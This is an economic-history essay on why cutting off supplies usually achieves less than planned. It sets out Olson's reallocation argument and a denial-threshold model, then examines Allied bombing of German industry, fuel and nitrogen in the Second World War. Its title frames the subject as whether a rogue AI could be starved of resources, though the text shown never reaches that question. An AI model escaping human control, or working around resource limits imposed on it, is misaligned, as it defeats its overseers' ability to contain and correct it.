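# Why cutting off supplies usually achieves less than planned, and whether a rogue AI could be starved of resources

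## The argument that shortages fall on the least important uses

Input denial is an attempt to weaken an adversary by cutting off a good it uses, such as food, oil, machine parts or computer chips. Navies do this by blockade and air forces by bombing factories. In peacetime, governments use embargoes or export controls, which are laws forbidding firms to sell certain goods to certain buyers. The attacker hopes the shortage will force the adversary to stop fighting, or to stop whatever else the attacker objects to.

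Attempts to cut off a country's supplies have a poor record. *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (Harrison, 2020) cites a survey of peacetime sanctions, a broader category that includes financial measures, which found at least partial success in a third of 174 cases between 1915 and 2003. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier edition of the survey and put the number of real successes near zero. Wartime blockades and bombing campaigns helped win wars, but usually later and less decisively than their planners expected. One explanation is that a country short of a good gives up its least important uses of it and keeps supplying the rest. The American economist Mancur Olson gave this argument its classic form in the early 1960s.

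Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, a survey of three centuries of cases, call an armed attack on an economy "economic warfare" and use "sanctions" only for peaceful, legal measures. Both can target the adversary's money or its supplies. In the Napoleonic Wars, navies mostly targeted money, seizing cargoes and closing export markets so that the enemy could not earn the gold to pay for its war. By the two world wars, blockading powers mainly wanted to stop imports, and long-range bombers then let them attack domestic production as well. Input denial means targeting supplies, in war or in peace. It reduces an army's ability to replace its weapons but doesn't affect the weapons it already has, so it matters only in conflicts that last long enough for the army to need replacements.

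### The economy as a chain

The belief that one missing input could bring down a whole country predates bomber aircraft. In 1899 the financier Jan Bloch warned that any interference with Britain's food imports would endanger the country more than a lost battle, and estimated that it would run out of food three months into a war. A decade later the journalist Norman Angell argued, in a book that sold two million copies, that factories cut off from materials and markets would close and leave their workers destitute. Both men were arguing that nobody could sensibly fight a modern war. According to Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, some readers, particularly in the British Admiralty, concluded instead that if trade was so vital, a blockade might win a war by itself. They all pictured the economy as fragile, with long supply chains that would carry a shock from one part to all the others.

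Input-output analysis gave that picture an exact form, though the economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s to describe how industries trade with one another, not to pick bombing targets. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's output gives a coefficient, the quantity of one good needed to make one unit of another. Leontief treated these coefficients as fixed. If a lorry takes one tonne of steel and 20 bearings, then 100 tonnes of steel and 1,000 bearings make only 50 lorries, because the bearings run out and the other 50 tonnes of steel lie idle. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is zero.

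An economy's total output x must cover what industries use up and what final users take, so x = Ax + d, where A is the table of coefficients and d is final demand. Solving for x gives (I − A)⁻¹d, which includes every indirect requirement, such as the bearings in the lorries that carry coal for making steel. A planner looking for targets can see from this which goods go into nearly everything, and losing any of them looks crippling.

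Even with fixed coefficients in each factory, a 50 per cent cut in bearings halves everything only if the country goes on wanting tanks, tractors and prams in the same ratio as before. If it can do without the prams, it can send the remaining bearings to the tank works without contradicting Leontief's arithmetic. A commentary on Olson's work for the economics site VoxEU accordingly describes the view he criticised as assuming fixed coefficients in consumption as well as in production. The argument that follows depends mostly on the assumption about consumption.

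### What the target analysts already knew

Wartime planners allowed for an enemy's ability to absorb shortages. In September 1942 a few American civilians, mostly economists, set up the Enemy Objectives Unit in London to advise the US air forces on what to bomb. *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, by Rostow, a member of the unit, lists "cushion, depth, pattern of consumption, pipeline" among its "unlovely but useful phrases". The pattern of consumption was the division of a good among its military and civilian uses; the unit got such figures for ball bearings and spark plugs from the British Ministry of Supply. The pipeline held the finished and half-finished goods on their way to the front. Depth was distance from the front in the production process, so steel was deeper than a finished fighter. The cushion was the stocks, idle capacity and low-priority uses that the enemy could give up before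 its forces suffered.

In an April 1943 report, the unit estimated the delay by comparing Germany's monthly losses of each weapon with the number in service. Germany had about 2,000 fighters and lost 650 a month, so its losses equalled the whole force every three months. The equivalent period was ten months for tanks and fifty for submarines and army lorries. Using assumptions the report itself called optimistic, the unit calculated that if bearing production stopped completely, fighter strength would take five months to fall by half and tank strength nine. Without replacements, losses of 650 a month would halve the fighter force in about a month and a half, so stocks and supplies already in the pipeline accounted for roughly three and a half months of the delay.

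The analysts also considered the movement of goods from civilian to military use. Rostow recalled in a 1991 talk, *Waging Economic Warfare From London*, that they had to allow for the Germans reducing the effect of an attack "by diverting civilian output or services to military purposes", or drawing on stocks while they made repairs. The analysts were using most of Olson's argument nearly twenty years before he made it.

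In Washington, air staff analysts and then a Committee of Operations Analysts worked along similar lines. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes their trouble in finding out how much the enemy needed of each product. The industrialists they consulted tended to assume that a country needs everything it uses. American railway experts told them that the network was already strained and that any reduction in capacity would be serious. After further study, the analysts estimated that the United States could lose almost a third of its railway capacity without harming the war effort. They put the figure for Germany at 31 per cent. Some observers thought the estimates were defeatist.

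The search for a keystone survived from the older view. In its report of March 1943, the committee preferred heavy destruction in "a few really essential industries or services" to light damage in many, and suggested that the loss of some sixty targets might paralyse the Axis war effort. So the analysts estimated the cushion in each industry and looked for one where it was thin. Their method was sound within limits, but it depended on knowing the German pattern of consumption, and where the committee lacked information, it assumed that German industry resembled American industry. Rostow's unit favoured ball bearings. The 1943 raids on them had almost no visible effect on German arms output and became Olson's best-known example.

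### Olson's objection

Olson, who later became famous for work on collective action, made the case in a 1962 article on the choice of bombing targets and in a 1963 book on Britain's wartime food supply. Olson objected to planners calling certain goods "essential", because it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury", not the type of good. Nearly every good has critical uses, on which the adversary's main aim depends, and low-priority uses, which the adversary can stop with little harm to that aim. Petrol, for example, moves tanks and also takes families to the seaside. An attacker who sinks a tanker reduces the supply of fuel, but the adversary chooses which journeys to cancel.

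This argument rests on the economist's distinction between total and marginal value. Food as a whole is worth more than almost anything, since people die without it. But people in an integrated market economy buy each good until another dollar spent on it is worth about as much to them as a dollar spent on anything else, so the last dollar spent on food buys something like a second pudding. Losing the first few per cent of the supply therefore does little harm, even though losing the last few per cent would be a catastrophe. A planner who ranks targets by how much the country depends on the whole good will overestimate the harm from a partial attack.

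The adversary can respond to a shortage in two ways, both of which Olson called substitution. It can move the scarce good from low-priority uses to critical ones, which this report calls reallocation. Or it can replace the good with something else in the same use, as when an engineer fits a plain bearing instead of a ball bearing. This report uses "substitution" only for the second. The distinction matters because a country with no alternative to oil can still reallocate it by stopping civilian driving, whereas an army that has already stopped every use except the critical one must find a replacement or go short.

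### The denial threshold

A small model shows how much protection reallocation gives. Let S be the adversary's normal supply of a good and R the amount that its critical uses require. If whatever remains after an attack goes to the critical uses first, they suffer only when supply drops below R. The attacker must remove more than S − R. As a share of the supply, this is

denial threshold = 1 − R/S

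If the adversary's supply S is 100 and its critical requirement R is 30, it can lose 70 per cent of its supply before any critical use goes short. If substitutes can replace a third of the critical requirement, R falls to 20 and the loss the adversary can absorb rises to 80 per cent. If proportions are fixed throughout, any cut reduces critical uses, and a 50 per cent cut halves the output of both tanks and prams.

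| Share of supply removed | Critical uses met, fixed proportions | Critical uses met, reallocation | Critical uses met, reallocation and substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 33% | 67% |

A 50 per cent cut reduces the low-priority users' share from 70 units to 20, a loss of more than 70 per cent, while the critical uses lose nothing. The table also suggests why attackers misjudge their progress. An air force that has destroyed 60 per cent of an industry sees no military effect and may well conclude that it chose the wrong industry, even though it is only ten percentage points short of the threshold beyond which critical uses lose supplies. Past that threshold, each further unit removed takes away more than 3 per cent of the critical requirement.

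When supply falls below the threshold, stocks can cover the gap for a time. If an attack cuts supply to 20 units a month and the need is 30, a stock of 60 units lasts six months.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of R to S, and both can change. The analysts' figure of 31 per cent for German railways implies that the war effort needed 69 per cent of their capacity, which left a much smaller margin than in the example. A country can also shrink its own margin by preparing for a blockade. Broadberry and Harrison describe how Germany, Italy and Japan cut their imports in the 1930s to become self-sufficient. The three countries began with imports they could do without or make at home, so what remained was increasingly oil, ore and other things they could not produce. If a country cuts S from 100 to 50 while R stays at 30, its threshold falls from 70 to 40 per cent. It looks safer because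 it imports less, but a given percentage cut now does more harm.

The formula's weak point is R, which nobody observes directly in peacetime. Even the railway experts badly misjudged it for their own industry. The argument can also become circular. If a historian infers from a blockade's failure that the critical uses must have been small, no failure could ever count against the theory. A proper test needs independent evidence of who was using the good and who stopped.

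### What the argument requires

Olson did not think that reallocation always works. It requires many low-priority uses, which are more common in rich countries. Bloch was most wrong on this point, because in the First World War living conditions declined fastest in the continent's less modernised, more agrarian economies, which by his reasoning should have held out longest. For reallocation to work, the cut also has to be partial, leaving enough for the critical uses.

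Shortages fall on the least important uses only if someone can redirect what is left. In a market, rising prices partly do this, because the users who value the good least stop buying it, although those who stop may just be the poorest. Governments at war add rationing and direct orders. Where markets are poorly connected and officials cannot enforce their orders, low-priority users may go on consuming the good while critical ones run out. According to the *VoxEU* commentary, this and poverty are why some countries that entered the Second World War nearly self-sufficient in food still failed to feed their people. Harrison compares a working economy to a network that repairs itself, in which other parts pull in resources to fill a gap. The comparison implies that railways and canals are an exception, because those resources travel along them.

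Reallocation also takes time, and defenders have usually had plenty because attacks built up slowly. According to Harrison's figures, German submarines in the First World War took 14 months to sink the first tenth of the shipping they would eventually sink, and 33 months of a 52-month war to reach half. Allied bombers in the Second World War took 47 months to drop the first tenth of the tonnage they aimed at the German economy. A government can plan around an attack that grows this slowly. But if it lost most of its supply in a week and had no stocks, it might be unable to reallocate fast enough, even if its critical uses needed only a small share of the supply.

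### Costs that build up

Coping with a shortage still weakens a country. Broadberry and Harrison extend Olson's argument over several periods. In the first, the country loses part of its supply and manages by dropping low-priority uses, drawing on stocks and finding substitutes. An observer sees no damage to the war effort. But the substitutes take more labour and materials than the originals did, stocks are lower, and the country has already made the easy savings. It enters the next period with smaller reserves and needs more resources to supply everything, including the goods it regards as essential. If the attack continues, it has to economise again from this weaker position.

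In the model, a 50 per cent cut leaves the adversary with 50 units, of which its critical uses need 30. Suppose that each year of shortage raises the critical requirement by 5 units, because improvised parts wear out sooner and old machines need more upkeep. After four years the requirement reaches 50. In the fifth year critical uses begin to suffer, even though the attacker has done nothing more.

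Broadberry and Harrison call the shifting of these costs onto civilians the displacement effect. A government under attack protects its own priorities by taking resources from people outside the ruling group, even when the attacker targets only the regime. If an embargo cuts off military goods or a ruler's export earnings, the government can make up its loss from everyone else's share. In South Africa and Rhodesia, white elites passed much of the cost of sanctions on to African workers.

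The process has a limit, since civilians can give up only what they have. The limit is partly physical, set by hunger and exhaustion, and partly moral and political, set by how long people will keep working harder for less and how nervous their leaders become about asking them to. Nobody knows beforehand where the limit lies. Attacks can even raise it, because bombed or blockaded people are often angry enough to accept hardships they would refuse in peacetime.

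The limit also exposes a simplification in the model, which treats civilian uses as separate from critical ones even though civilians make the weapons. By Harrison's account, when Britain's war effort peaked in June 1943, nearly a quarter of the working population was in the armed forces and another quarter worked in war industries or supplied them. A third quarter worked in basic industry, utilities and government. The remaining quarter, perhaps a little more, provided food, clothing and other services for everyone. Cutting a munitions worker's coal ration may do no harm for a month, but over three winters it reduces munitions output. So the longer a war lasts, the more of the apparently low-priority uses turn out to be critical, and the lower the threshold falls.

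### Why economic attack needs force beside it

Broadberry and Harrison think it is not enough for an attacker to wait for costs to accumulate, and they find no case in which economic warfare alone could have won a protracted war. They explain that fighting destroys equipment the adversary has to replace, which in the model raises the critical requirement R, while blockade and bombing reduce supply S. If battle losses raise R in the example from 30 to 60, the threshold falls from 70 to 40 per cent, and a 50 per cent cut that was harmless before now hurts. Harrison calls combat and economic warfare complements in the strict sense that more of either raises the return on the other.

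In peacetime, force serves instead to limit how a country can respond to sanctions. The country can otherwise look for new allies, seize the resources it lacks, or start a war before its strength drains away. Japan chose war in December 1941, after the United States had restricted its oil. Sanctions get quick results only when a much stronger coalition closes off these options, as when the League of Nations threatened Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925. In *Economic Warfare and Sanctions Since 1688*, Broadberry and Harrison (2026) sum up the conditions for success as time and either force or a credible threat of it.

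The claim about force is plausible but hard to test. States turn to economic warfare mainly in long wars, when they are already fighting by every other means, so there are few examples of a serious economic attack on its own. Harrison estimates that at least 80 per cent of what scholars think they know about economic warfare is based on the case of Germany between 1914 and 1945.

### Rival explanations

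A blockade that achieves less than planned is not by itself evidence of reallocation, because the good may have kept arriving. In 1914 and 1915, German trade that could no longer use the North Sea ports moved through the Netherlands and Sweden. Such leakage spares the adversary the shortage that the attacker intended. Weak enforcement has the same result. The League of Nations imposed broad sanctions on Italy over its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935, but left them largely unenforced for fear of a wider war and soon dropped them. Military defence can also keep supplies up, as when convoys protected British merchant ships from submarines. And the adversary may rebuild what it has lost, sometimes faster than the attacker can destroy it again.

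Supply and use of the good change differently under each of these explanations. With leakage, weak enforcement or successful defence, the total supply never falls very far, and both civilians and soldiers keep most of what they had. With rebuilding, the total falls and then recovers. With reallocation, the total should fall and stay down, and low-priority uses should shrink by a larger proportion than critical ones. If weapons output holds steady while arms factories use less of the good, the cause is substitution.

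Several of these responses to a shortage usually happen at once, and they overlap. When the German government rebuilt its bombed bearing plants at new sites, it took the labour and capital from other work. Engineers would call that rebuilding, but for Olson the economy was also giving up something less important, in this case goods that had not been bombed.

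## Germany, 1942 to mid-1944: civilian industry absorbed the bombing

Allied bombing of the German economy was light at first. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025), a study of economic warfare between Britain and Germany, gives an average of about 7,000 tons of bombs a quarter on economic targets from April 1941 to March 1943, and 81,000 tons a quarter over the next fifteen months. The increase began in the spring of 1943, when the Royal Air Force (RAF) opened a campaign against the Ruhr, the centre of German heavy industry. Yet the statistician Rolf Wagenführ's index, the usual measure of German war production, tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944. As the war ended, two teams of Allied investigators went into Germany to find out what the bombing had done, and most later accounts start from their figures.

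### The American survey

According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), the US Secretary of War founded the Survey in November 1944, with places for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 600 enlisted men. Its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. The staff followed close behind the front because records were disappearing, and found documents in bank vaults, barns and caves. They inspected several hundred factories and towns and questioned thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving political and military leaders, but could not visit targets in territory held by the Soviet army. They wrote some 200 reports, which, as Abelshauser (1999) points out, assessed Germany's whole economic mobilisation as well as the bomb damage.

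The Survey concluded that Germany fought the first part of the war with its economy only partly mobilised. Hitler expected short campaigns. In September 1941 he was so sure he had beaten the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in arms production. German arms output in 1940 and 1941 was generally below Britain's, and the leadership called for an all-out effort only after the defeat outside Moscow that winter. Even then, much of German industry kept working a single shift, the average working week was shorter than Britain's, and fewer women entered industry than in the First World War. Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942, tripled arms output. The Survey attributed this mainly to better management and took it as a measure of how much capacity had been wasted.

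According to the Survey, the German economy had enough slack to withstand a great deal of bombing. Factories had more machinery than they used, so managers could replace a wrecked lathe with an idle one. Shops and households held large stocks after several years of high consumption. Foreign labour had enlarged the workforce enough for the government to send many people to clear rubble and repair plants without losing much essential production. The Survey's most striking example is the aircraft industry. In February 1944 American bombers began a series of raids that hit every known aircraft plant in Germany within weeks, yet the German air force accepted more new aircraft in March than in January. The plants had been running well below capacity, most of their machine tools survived the destruction of the buildings, and a special staff split production among many small sites.

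Overall, the Survey still judged Allied air power to have been "decisive in the war in Western Europe" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe*). But the decisive effects came late. The Survey found that RAF raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 "did not substantially affect the course of German war production".

Its analysts estimated the loss by studying ten bombed cities in detail. Output usually dropped after a raid and recovered most of the way within a few weeks, partly because the large factories stood on the edges of the cities, where fewer bombs fell. The analysts estimated how many months of output each city had lost to the raids, directly and indirectly. Together the ten cities had lost 2.71 per cent of a year's German production to 39,900 tons of bombs, or about 0.07 per cent per thousand tons. The analysts then applied this rate to the total tonnage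 dropped in area raids, which targeted the built-up parts of towns, and estimated losses of 2.5 per cent of total production in 1942, 9 per cent in 1943 and 17 per cent in 1944.

A constant rate is a crude assumption, because it treats the thousandth ton dropped on a city as doing as much harm as the first, though later bombs often fell on rubble and the Germans were getting better at repairs. At that rate the figure for 1944 corresponds to about 250,000 tons, more than six times the tonnage in the sample. The British team's estimates for the two halves of that year, 5.7 and 9 per cent, average less than half the American one. A worse problem for Olson's argument is that the American figures cover all production, so we can't tell from them whether Germany lost weapons or civilian goods.

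### Bombed towns and untouched towns

The British Bombing Survey Unit, a smaller team under Solly Zuckerman, did separate the two. According to Harrison and Voth, it compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had been largely spared, using monthly output by town and branch of industry from April 1943 to June 1944. Output rose in both groups because Speer's reforms were raising production everywhere, but it rose less in the bombed towns, and the unit attributed the shortfall to the raids. The shortfall was 13.7 per cent for total output but only 6 per cent for war output, and the loss shrank over time. The unit concluded that the Germans were learning to shift the damage onto civilian industry.

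Civilian industry lost much more than war industry, which rebuilding and good air defences don't explain by themselves, though they could explain a small overall loss. If war factories made half the output of these towns, a 6 per cent loss in those factories and a 13.7 per cent loss overall mean that civilian industry lost about 21 per cent. The half is only illustrative, but with any share between 40 and 60 per cent, the civilian loss is at least three times the military one. Reallocation would produce this pattern, and few other cases offer evidence as direct. Comparing towns also removes the effect of anything that raised output across the whole country.

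The unit also extended its findings to Germany as a whole. The last column below shows the second figure in each row divided by the first.

| Period | Loss of all industrial output | Loss of war output | War loss relative to total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.7 |
| First half of 1943 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 0.9 |
| Second half of 1943 | 10.5% | 6.9% | 0.7 |
| First half of 1944 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.4 |

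The losses of 1942 are too small for their ratio to mean much. In the first half of 1943, when the heavy raids began, war industry suffered almost in proportion to everything else. A year later, its proportional losses were less than half those of everything else. The ratio also falls, from about 0.7 to 0.2, in the lower estimates the unit preferred, which left out iron and steel processing. So the Germans seem to have taken about a year to learn how to protect war industry.

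Another possible reason for the gap between civilian and war output is where the bombs fell. Clothing factories often stood near city centres and arms factories on the outskirts, so an area raid would hit civilian industry harder even if nobody in Germany reallocated anything. The American study of Hamburg, where RAF raids in the summer of 1943 destroyed about a third of the houses, found that textiles and food processing lost more output than machinery and aircraft, partly because they took more damage and partly because the authorities repaired the war plants first and sent them workers from other industries. But since the city centres stayed in the same place, location alone can't easily explain the fall in the ratio.

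Berlin provides independent evidence of which businesses gave up resources. During the heavy raids of the winter of 1943–44, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister who also governed the city, was stricter than officials elsewhere about closing shops, hotels and trades such as bookbinding. Clothing firms, printers, banks and insurance companies had to release staff to the army or to arms factories. Berlin's arms output kept rising until late 1944.

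During the war, British intelligence estimated that Germany lost 9 per cent of its total production from March to December 1943, which is close to later estimates. But its analysts wrongly assumed that arms production had lost at least as large a share. They knew that consumer goods were short in Germany but expected the shortage to draw resources away from arms, when in fact the arms programme was one of the causes of the shortage.

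The comparison of towns covers only area raids, which made up a shrinking part of the bombing in 1944. It also can't detect harm that reached bombed and untouched towns alike. If a raid on one town stopped production of a part that factories in all 35 towns needed, output would drop in both groups and the gap between them would not change. Harrison and Voth therefore think the method may understate the damage. The method could also overstate the damage, because when a ministry moved an order from a bombed town to an untouched one, the bombed town's loss and the other's gain both widened the gap, though Germany as a whole had lost nothing. Zuckerman was not neutral either, because he had argued during the war for bombing railways, and a finding that town raids did little supported his argument.

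The unit also estimated how much every German arms plant could have made in each quarter and compared the total with actual output. The two matched until the spring of 1943. From then until June 1944, actual output was below potential by an average of 16 points a quarter, on an index where the monthly average for early 1942 is 100. Even with the effects that spread from town to town included, the estimated loss before mid-1944 was a few per cent of war production.

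The famous ball-bearing raids are weak evidence of civilian sacrifice, because several other factors helped protect war production. Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings. American bombers attacked them on 17 August and 14 October 1943, losing 36 of 200 aircraft in the first raid and 62 of 228 in the second, and Schweinfurt's September output was 35 per cent of its earlier level. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had "any measurable effect on essential war production". According to the VoxEU commentary, Olson's explanation was that a high proportion of ball bearings went into machines where plain bearings would have done, so few uses were essential. German engineers did redesign equipment to take plain bearings, but that is substitution more than reallocation. Stocks probably mattered as much. A census after the October raid found that the firms using bearings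 held eight million of them, which nobody in Berlin had known, and officials redistributed more than half. Because of their losses, the Americans did not raid Schweinfurt again for four months, and Germany used the time to move part of the industry elsewhere. Swedish makers also supplied the types Germany lacked most.

### How large was the civilian cushion?

The town comparison shows that civilian industry took most of the loss, but it doesn't confirm the Survey's belief that German civilians had been living well beforehand. The economist Nicholas Kaldor, who had worked on the Survey, wrote soon afterwards that Germany had not fought a "total war" and that there was no evidence its leaders had ruthlessly imposed sacrifices on their people for the sake of victory. Buchheim (2010) disputes that statement in *Der Mythos vom „Wohlleben“* ("the myth of the good life").

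Buchheim found that German living standards were already frugal when the war began, worsened from 1942–43 and reached their lowest point in 1945. The supply of consumer goods was at times even worse than the supply of food, and only a small elite in the party, the state and business lived comfortably. A 2005 review in the history journal sehepunkte adds that the government banned the sale of fresh bread, clothing makers used poorer cloth, and manufacturers who couldn't raise prices because of the price freeze let quality decline instead. Spending figures don't capture this decline in quality, so they probably overstate wartime consumption.

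The historians Richard Overy and Adam Tooze dispute the Survey's thesis, arguing that Germany committed itself early to a large war. Overy blames the disappointing arms output of 1940 and 1941 on bad management and military interference, despite plentiful resources. On the employment of women, critics of the Survey answer that fewer were left to recruit because a high proportion already had jobs in 1939, many of them on farms.

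Harrison and Voth reproduce rough national accounts by the economist Burton Klein, in Reichsmarks at 1939 prices. Government spending rose from 45 billion in 1939 to 77 billion in 1941, before Speer took office and before any serious bombing. That rise is hard to reconcile with the view that the economy was idling until the defeat at Moscow, and it supports Overy. Consumer spending fell from 71 billion to 62 billion over the same two years.

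A comparison with British consumer spending is more favorable to the Survey. The British unit's figures show that, relative to 1939, German consumption held up better than British consumption until 1943 and fell below it only in 1944.

| Year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 100 | 100 |
| 1940 | 87 | 93 |
| 1941 | 81 | 90 |
| 1942 | 79 | 81 |
| 1943 | 76 | 81 |
| 1944 | 77 | 73 |

The table measures each country against its own starting point. If Buchheim is right, Germans started with less to spare, and a 19 per cent cut could hurt them as much as a 24 per cent cut hurt the British. Nearly all of the fall in consumption by 1943 had happened by 1942, when the raids were still small, so rearmament and the blockade had taken much of what Germans could spare before heavy bombing began. Consumption then stayed level through the first year of heavy raids.

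By Klein's figures, annual German government spending rose by 64 billion Reichsmarks between 1939 and 1943. Growth in German output covered 21 billion of the increase, extra net imports 20 billion, lower consumer spending 14 billion (less than a quarter) and lower investment 9 billion. The imports came largely from conquered countries, which paid for most of them through the "occupation costs" that Germany charged. In 1943 Western Europe supplied 70 per cent of the revenue from these charges, and France alone more than 40 per cent. By 1944 foreigners made up one in five civilian workers in German industry, transport and agriculture, and many were forced to work there. Shifting much of the burden to foreigners in this way was the displacement effect on an international scale, and it probably helped German civilians hold their consumption steady in 1943. But according to sehepunkte, the plunder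 did not make up for the shortages that armament and the shrinking of consumer industries had caused.

The 9 billion from investment is doubtful. Klein counted 19 billion Reichsmarks of investment of every kind from 1941 to 1943, at the prices of the time. The economic historian Jonas Scherner, working from fuller records, has since found 19.1 billion in industrial plant and equipment alone. If Scherner is right, Germany had the spare machinery that impressed the Survey partly because it had spent heavily on building it. Some of Speer's increase would then have come from factories that others had started. Factories running a single shift did have machine hours to spare, but they could use them only if they found a second crew, and the army was taking the men.

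Speer's record has also been questioned. Scherner and Jochen Streb, in a 2016 study of the "mirage" in the German economic miracle, argue that the index of war production served to promote Speer's image. In Harrison and Voth's summary, the index hid occupied Europe's contribution and emphasized the growing numbers of large weapons while their quality and reliability declined. Harrison and Voth still judge the achievement real "to a considerable extent". An inflated index weakens the common argument that bombing can't have mattered because arms output tripled. The town comparison is safer, since an exaggeration that applied equally to all 35 towns would largely cancel out.

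So the Survey was right that Germany had slack but probably wrong about what kind. Its evidence of idle machines, oversized stocks and wasteful management holds up fairly well, but its picture of a comfortable home front does not. Waste protects an arms industry from bombing much as surplus consumer goods would, because managers can cut it before they cut tanks. The government also left some civilian slack unused. Speer could claim in June 1944 to have moved only 300,000 workers from consumer industries into armaments, out of a labour force of about 36 million. Regional party bosses fought to keep their local factories open. Nazi leaders remembered the strikes and revolution of 1918 and were afraid to ask civilians for more, particularly after heavy raids, when they increased production of furniture and textiles for people who had lost their homes. The limit on reallocation was therefore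 partly political, and Germany reached it while still producing some unnecessary goods.

### What the bombing cost all the same

Figures for lost war production leave out the large amount of weapons and labour that Germany diverted to air defence and bomb repair. More than half of the 93,000 military aircraft that Germany built after 1941 were fighters, and from 1942 more of its fighters served in the west and over Germany than on the Eastern Front. Speer recalled that in 1944 air defence took between a fifth and a half of various kinds of output, including heavy ammunition and optical and electronic equipment. Another 1 to 1.5 million people worked on air-raid precautions and bomb repair. This diverted effort was unavailable to the army facing the Soviet Union. In the simple model of a denial threshold, the diversion raised the critical requirement, because Germany needed more weapons to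 hold the same front.

Attacks on a critical industry also did more than the average suggests. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* estimated that the aircraft plants could have made 18,000 more aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944 than the 53,000 they reported. The loss was a quarter of the potential total, though the estimate depends on how much the analysts thought the industry could have built, and Germany might not have had the fuel or pilots to fly the missing planes.

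Some of that loss came from Germany's effort to protect its factories by dispersing them. Harrison and Voth report that Germany relocated 4,100 factories in the twelve months to November 1944, using more than 70 per cent of the available construction materials. The new sites were smaller and less efficient. German sources blamed dispersal for the loss of up to half of the possible output of Messerschmitt fighters between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. A factory split among several villages was hard to bomb, but components had to travel between the sites by rail, so the owners kept larger stocks and production depended more on the trains.

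## Germany, mid-1944 to 1945: fuel and railways, where reallocation ran out

In May 1944 Allied bombers turned to Germany's fuel plants, and in September they began heavy attacks on its railways and canals. War production, which had tripled since early 1941, peaked that summer and then fell until the surrender. Civilian industry had absorbed most of the earlier damage but could do little to offset these losses. Civilians used hardly any aviation fuel that could be diverted to the military, and without trains Germany could not move scarce goods from one user to another.

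### Fuel

Germany had little crude oil, so before the war it had built plants that made fuel from coal. This synthetic oil was already a substitute, and engineers had nothing to replace it with. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, Romania and Hungary supplied about a quarter of all liquid fuel in 1943, while 13 synthetic plants and three small new ones made all the aviation petrol. Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* puts the plants' share of aviation petrol at only 75 per cent. Paul Schneider, a director of German fuel production, told interviewers from CIOS, an Allied intelligence committee, that total output of aviation fuel in April 1944 was about 180,000 tons. The Survey attributes 175,000 tons to the synthetic plants alone, which fits better with the higher share.

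The bombers first struck the plants on 12 May and again on 28 May, and the main campaign followed the Normandy landings of 6 June. Before the attacks, the plants made an average of 310,000 tons of fuel a month. They made 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September, a loss of 97 per cent.

The government responded much as it had after the ball-bearing raids. It appointed a commissioner, Edmund Geilenberg, who had priority for labour and materials and put up to 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and underground sites. But a synthetic oil plant was too large and complex to split among several villages, and this time the bombers kept coming back. Leuna, the largest plant, was running again about ten days after the first raid. It reached 75 per cent of capacity in early July, stopped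 after a raid on the 7th, and was back to 53 per cent by the 19th, the day before the next raid. Leuna was hit by 22 raids that dropped 18,328 tons of bombs, about one and a half times the 12,000 tons dropped in the ball-bearing raids. From the first attack to the end of the war, its output averaged 9 per cent of capacity.

Stocks covered part of the gap. Germany began 1944 with 440,000 tons of aviation fuel, a little under three months' use at the 1943 rate. Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*, a transcription of the Survey's tables, lists 1.1 million tons produced and 1.4 million used in 1944, with 146,000 tons left at the end of the year.

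Germany could not have saved much more fuel by cutting civilian transport. Lorries carried less than 3 per cent of its commercial freight, and total petrol use had already fallen from 2.5 million tons in 1941 to 2.1 million in 1943. So the armed forces had to cut their own low-priority uses. The air force had reduced pilot training even before the oil campaign, and did so again in August 1944, when engine makers also shortened the final test run of each new aircraft engine from two hours to half an hour. Fuel shortages were already slowing tank divisions, as were combat losses and damaged railways. In December the army attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel, counting on capturing Allied stocks, and many tank units ran out. In January 1945 factories stopped making nearly all aircraft except jets. In February and March the army massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance,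 but they had no petrol to move, and Soviet troops overran them.

Training is an obvious thing to cut because the pilots flying this month don't depend on this month's students. The harm comes later, and heavier losses bring it sooner. Harrison and Voth report that by 1944 about 30 per cent of German fighter pilots were dying each month. At that rate, only about a third of a squadron's pilots would still be alive after three months, and the rest would be replacements with less flying time. Poorly trained pilots crash more often and die sooner in combat, so the air force needs even more replacements. In the threshold model, cutting training lowers the critical requirement for a few months and raises it afterwards.

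This spiral began before the fuel shortage. Long-range American fighters had been killing experienced pilots all winter, and the Survey judged that German fighters had ceased to offer effective opposition by the spring of 1944, before the oil raids began. The shortage made recovery much harder. The air force accepted a record 3,375 fighters in September 1944, but only a minority of them ever appeared in combat. The Survey could not establish what had happened to the others, but it listed shortages of petrol and pilots among the likely reasons for their absence.

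The oil plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen, which goes into both explosives and fertiliser. Farming received 54 per cent of the supply in the 1943–44 crop year, so the denial threshold was roughly a 54 per cent cut, the most Germany could lose before explosives suffered. This estimate uses allocations made before the shortage, so it doesn't depend on when explosives actually ran short. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons in early 1944 to about 20,000 at the end of the year, a cut of 73 per cent. Officials first planned to reduce the farmers' share to 25 per cent and then gave them nothing, which kept munitions factories supplied for several months. By the end of the year, though, total output was less than 60 per cent of what users outside farming had been taking. Factories began filling shells partly with rock salt, and anti-aircraft crews had orders to fire only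 at planes attacking the sites they were guarding.

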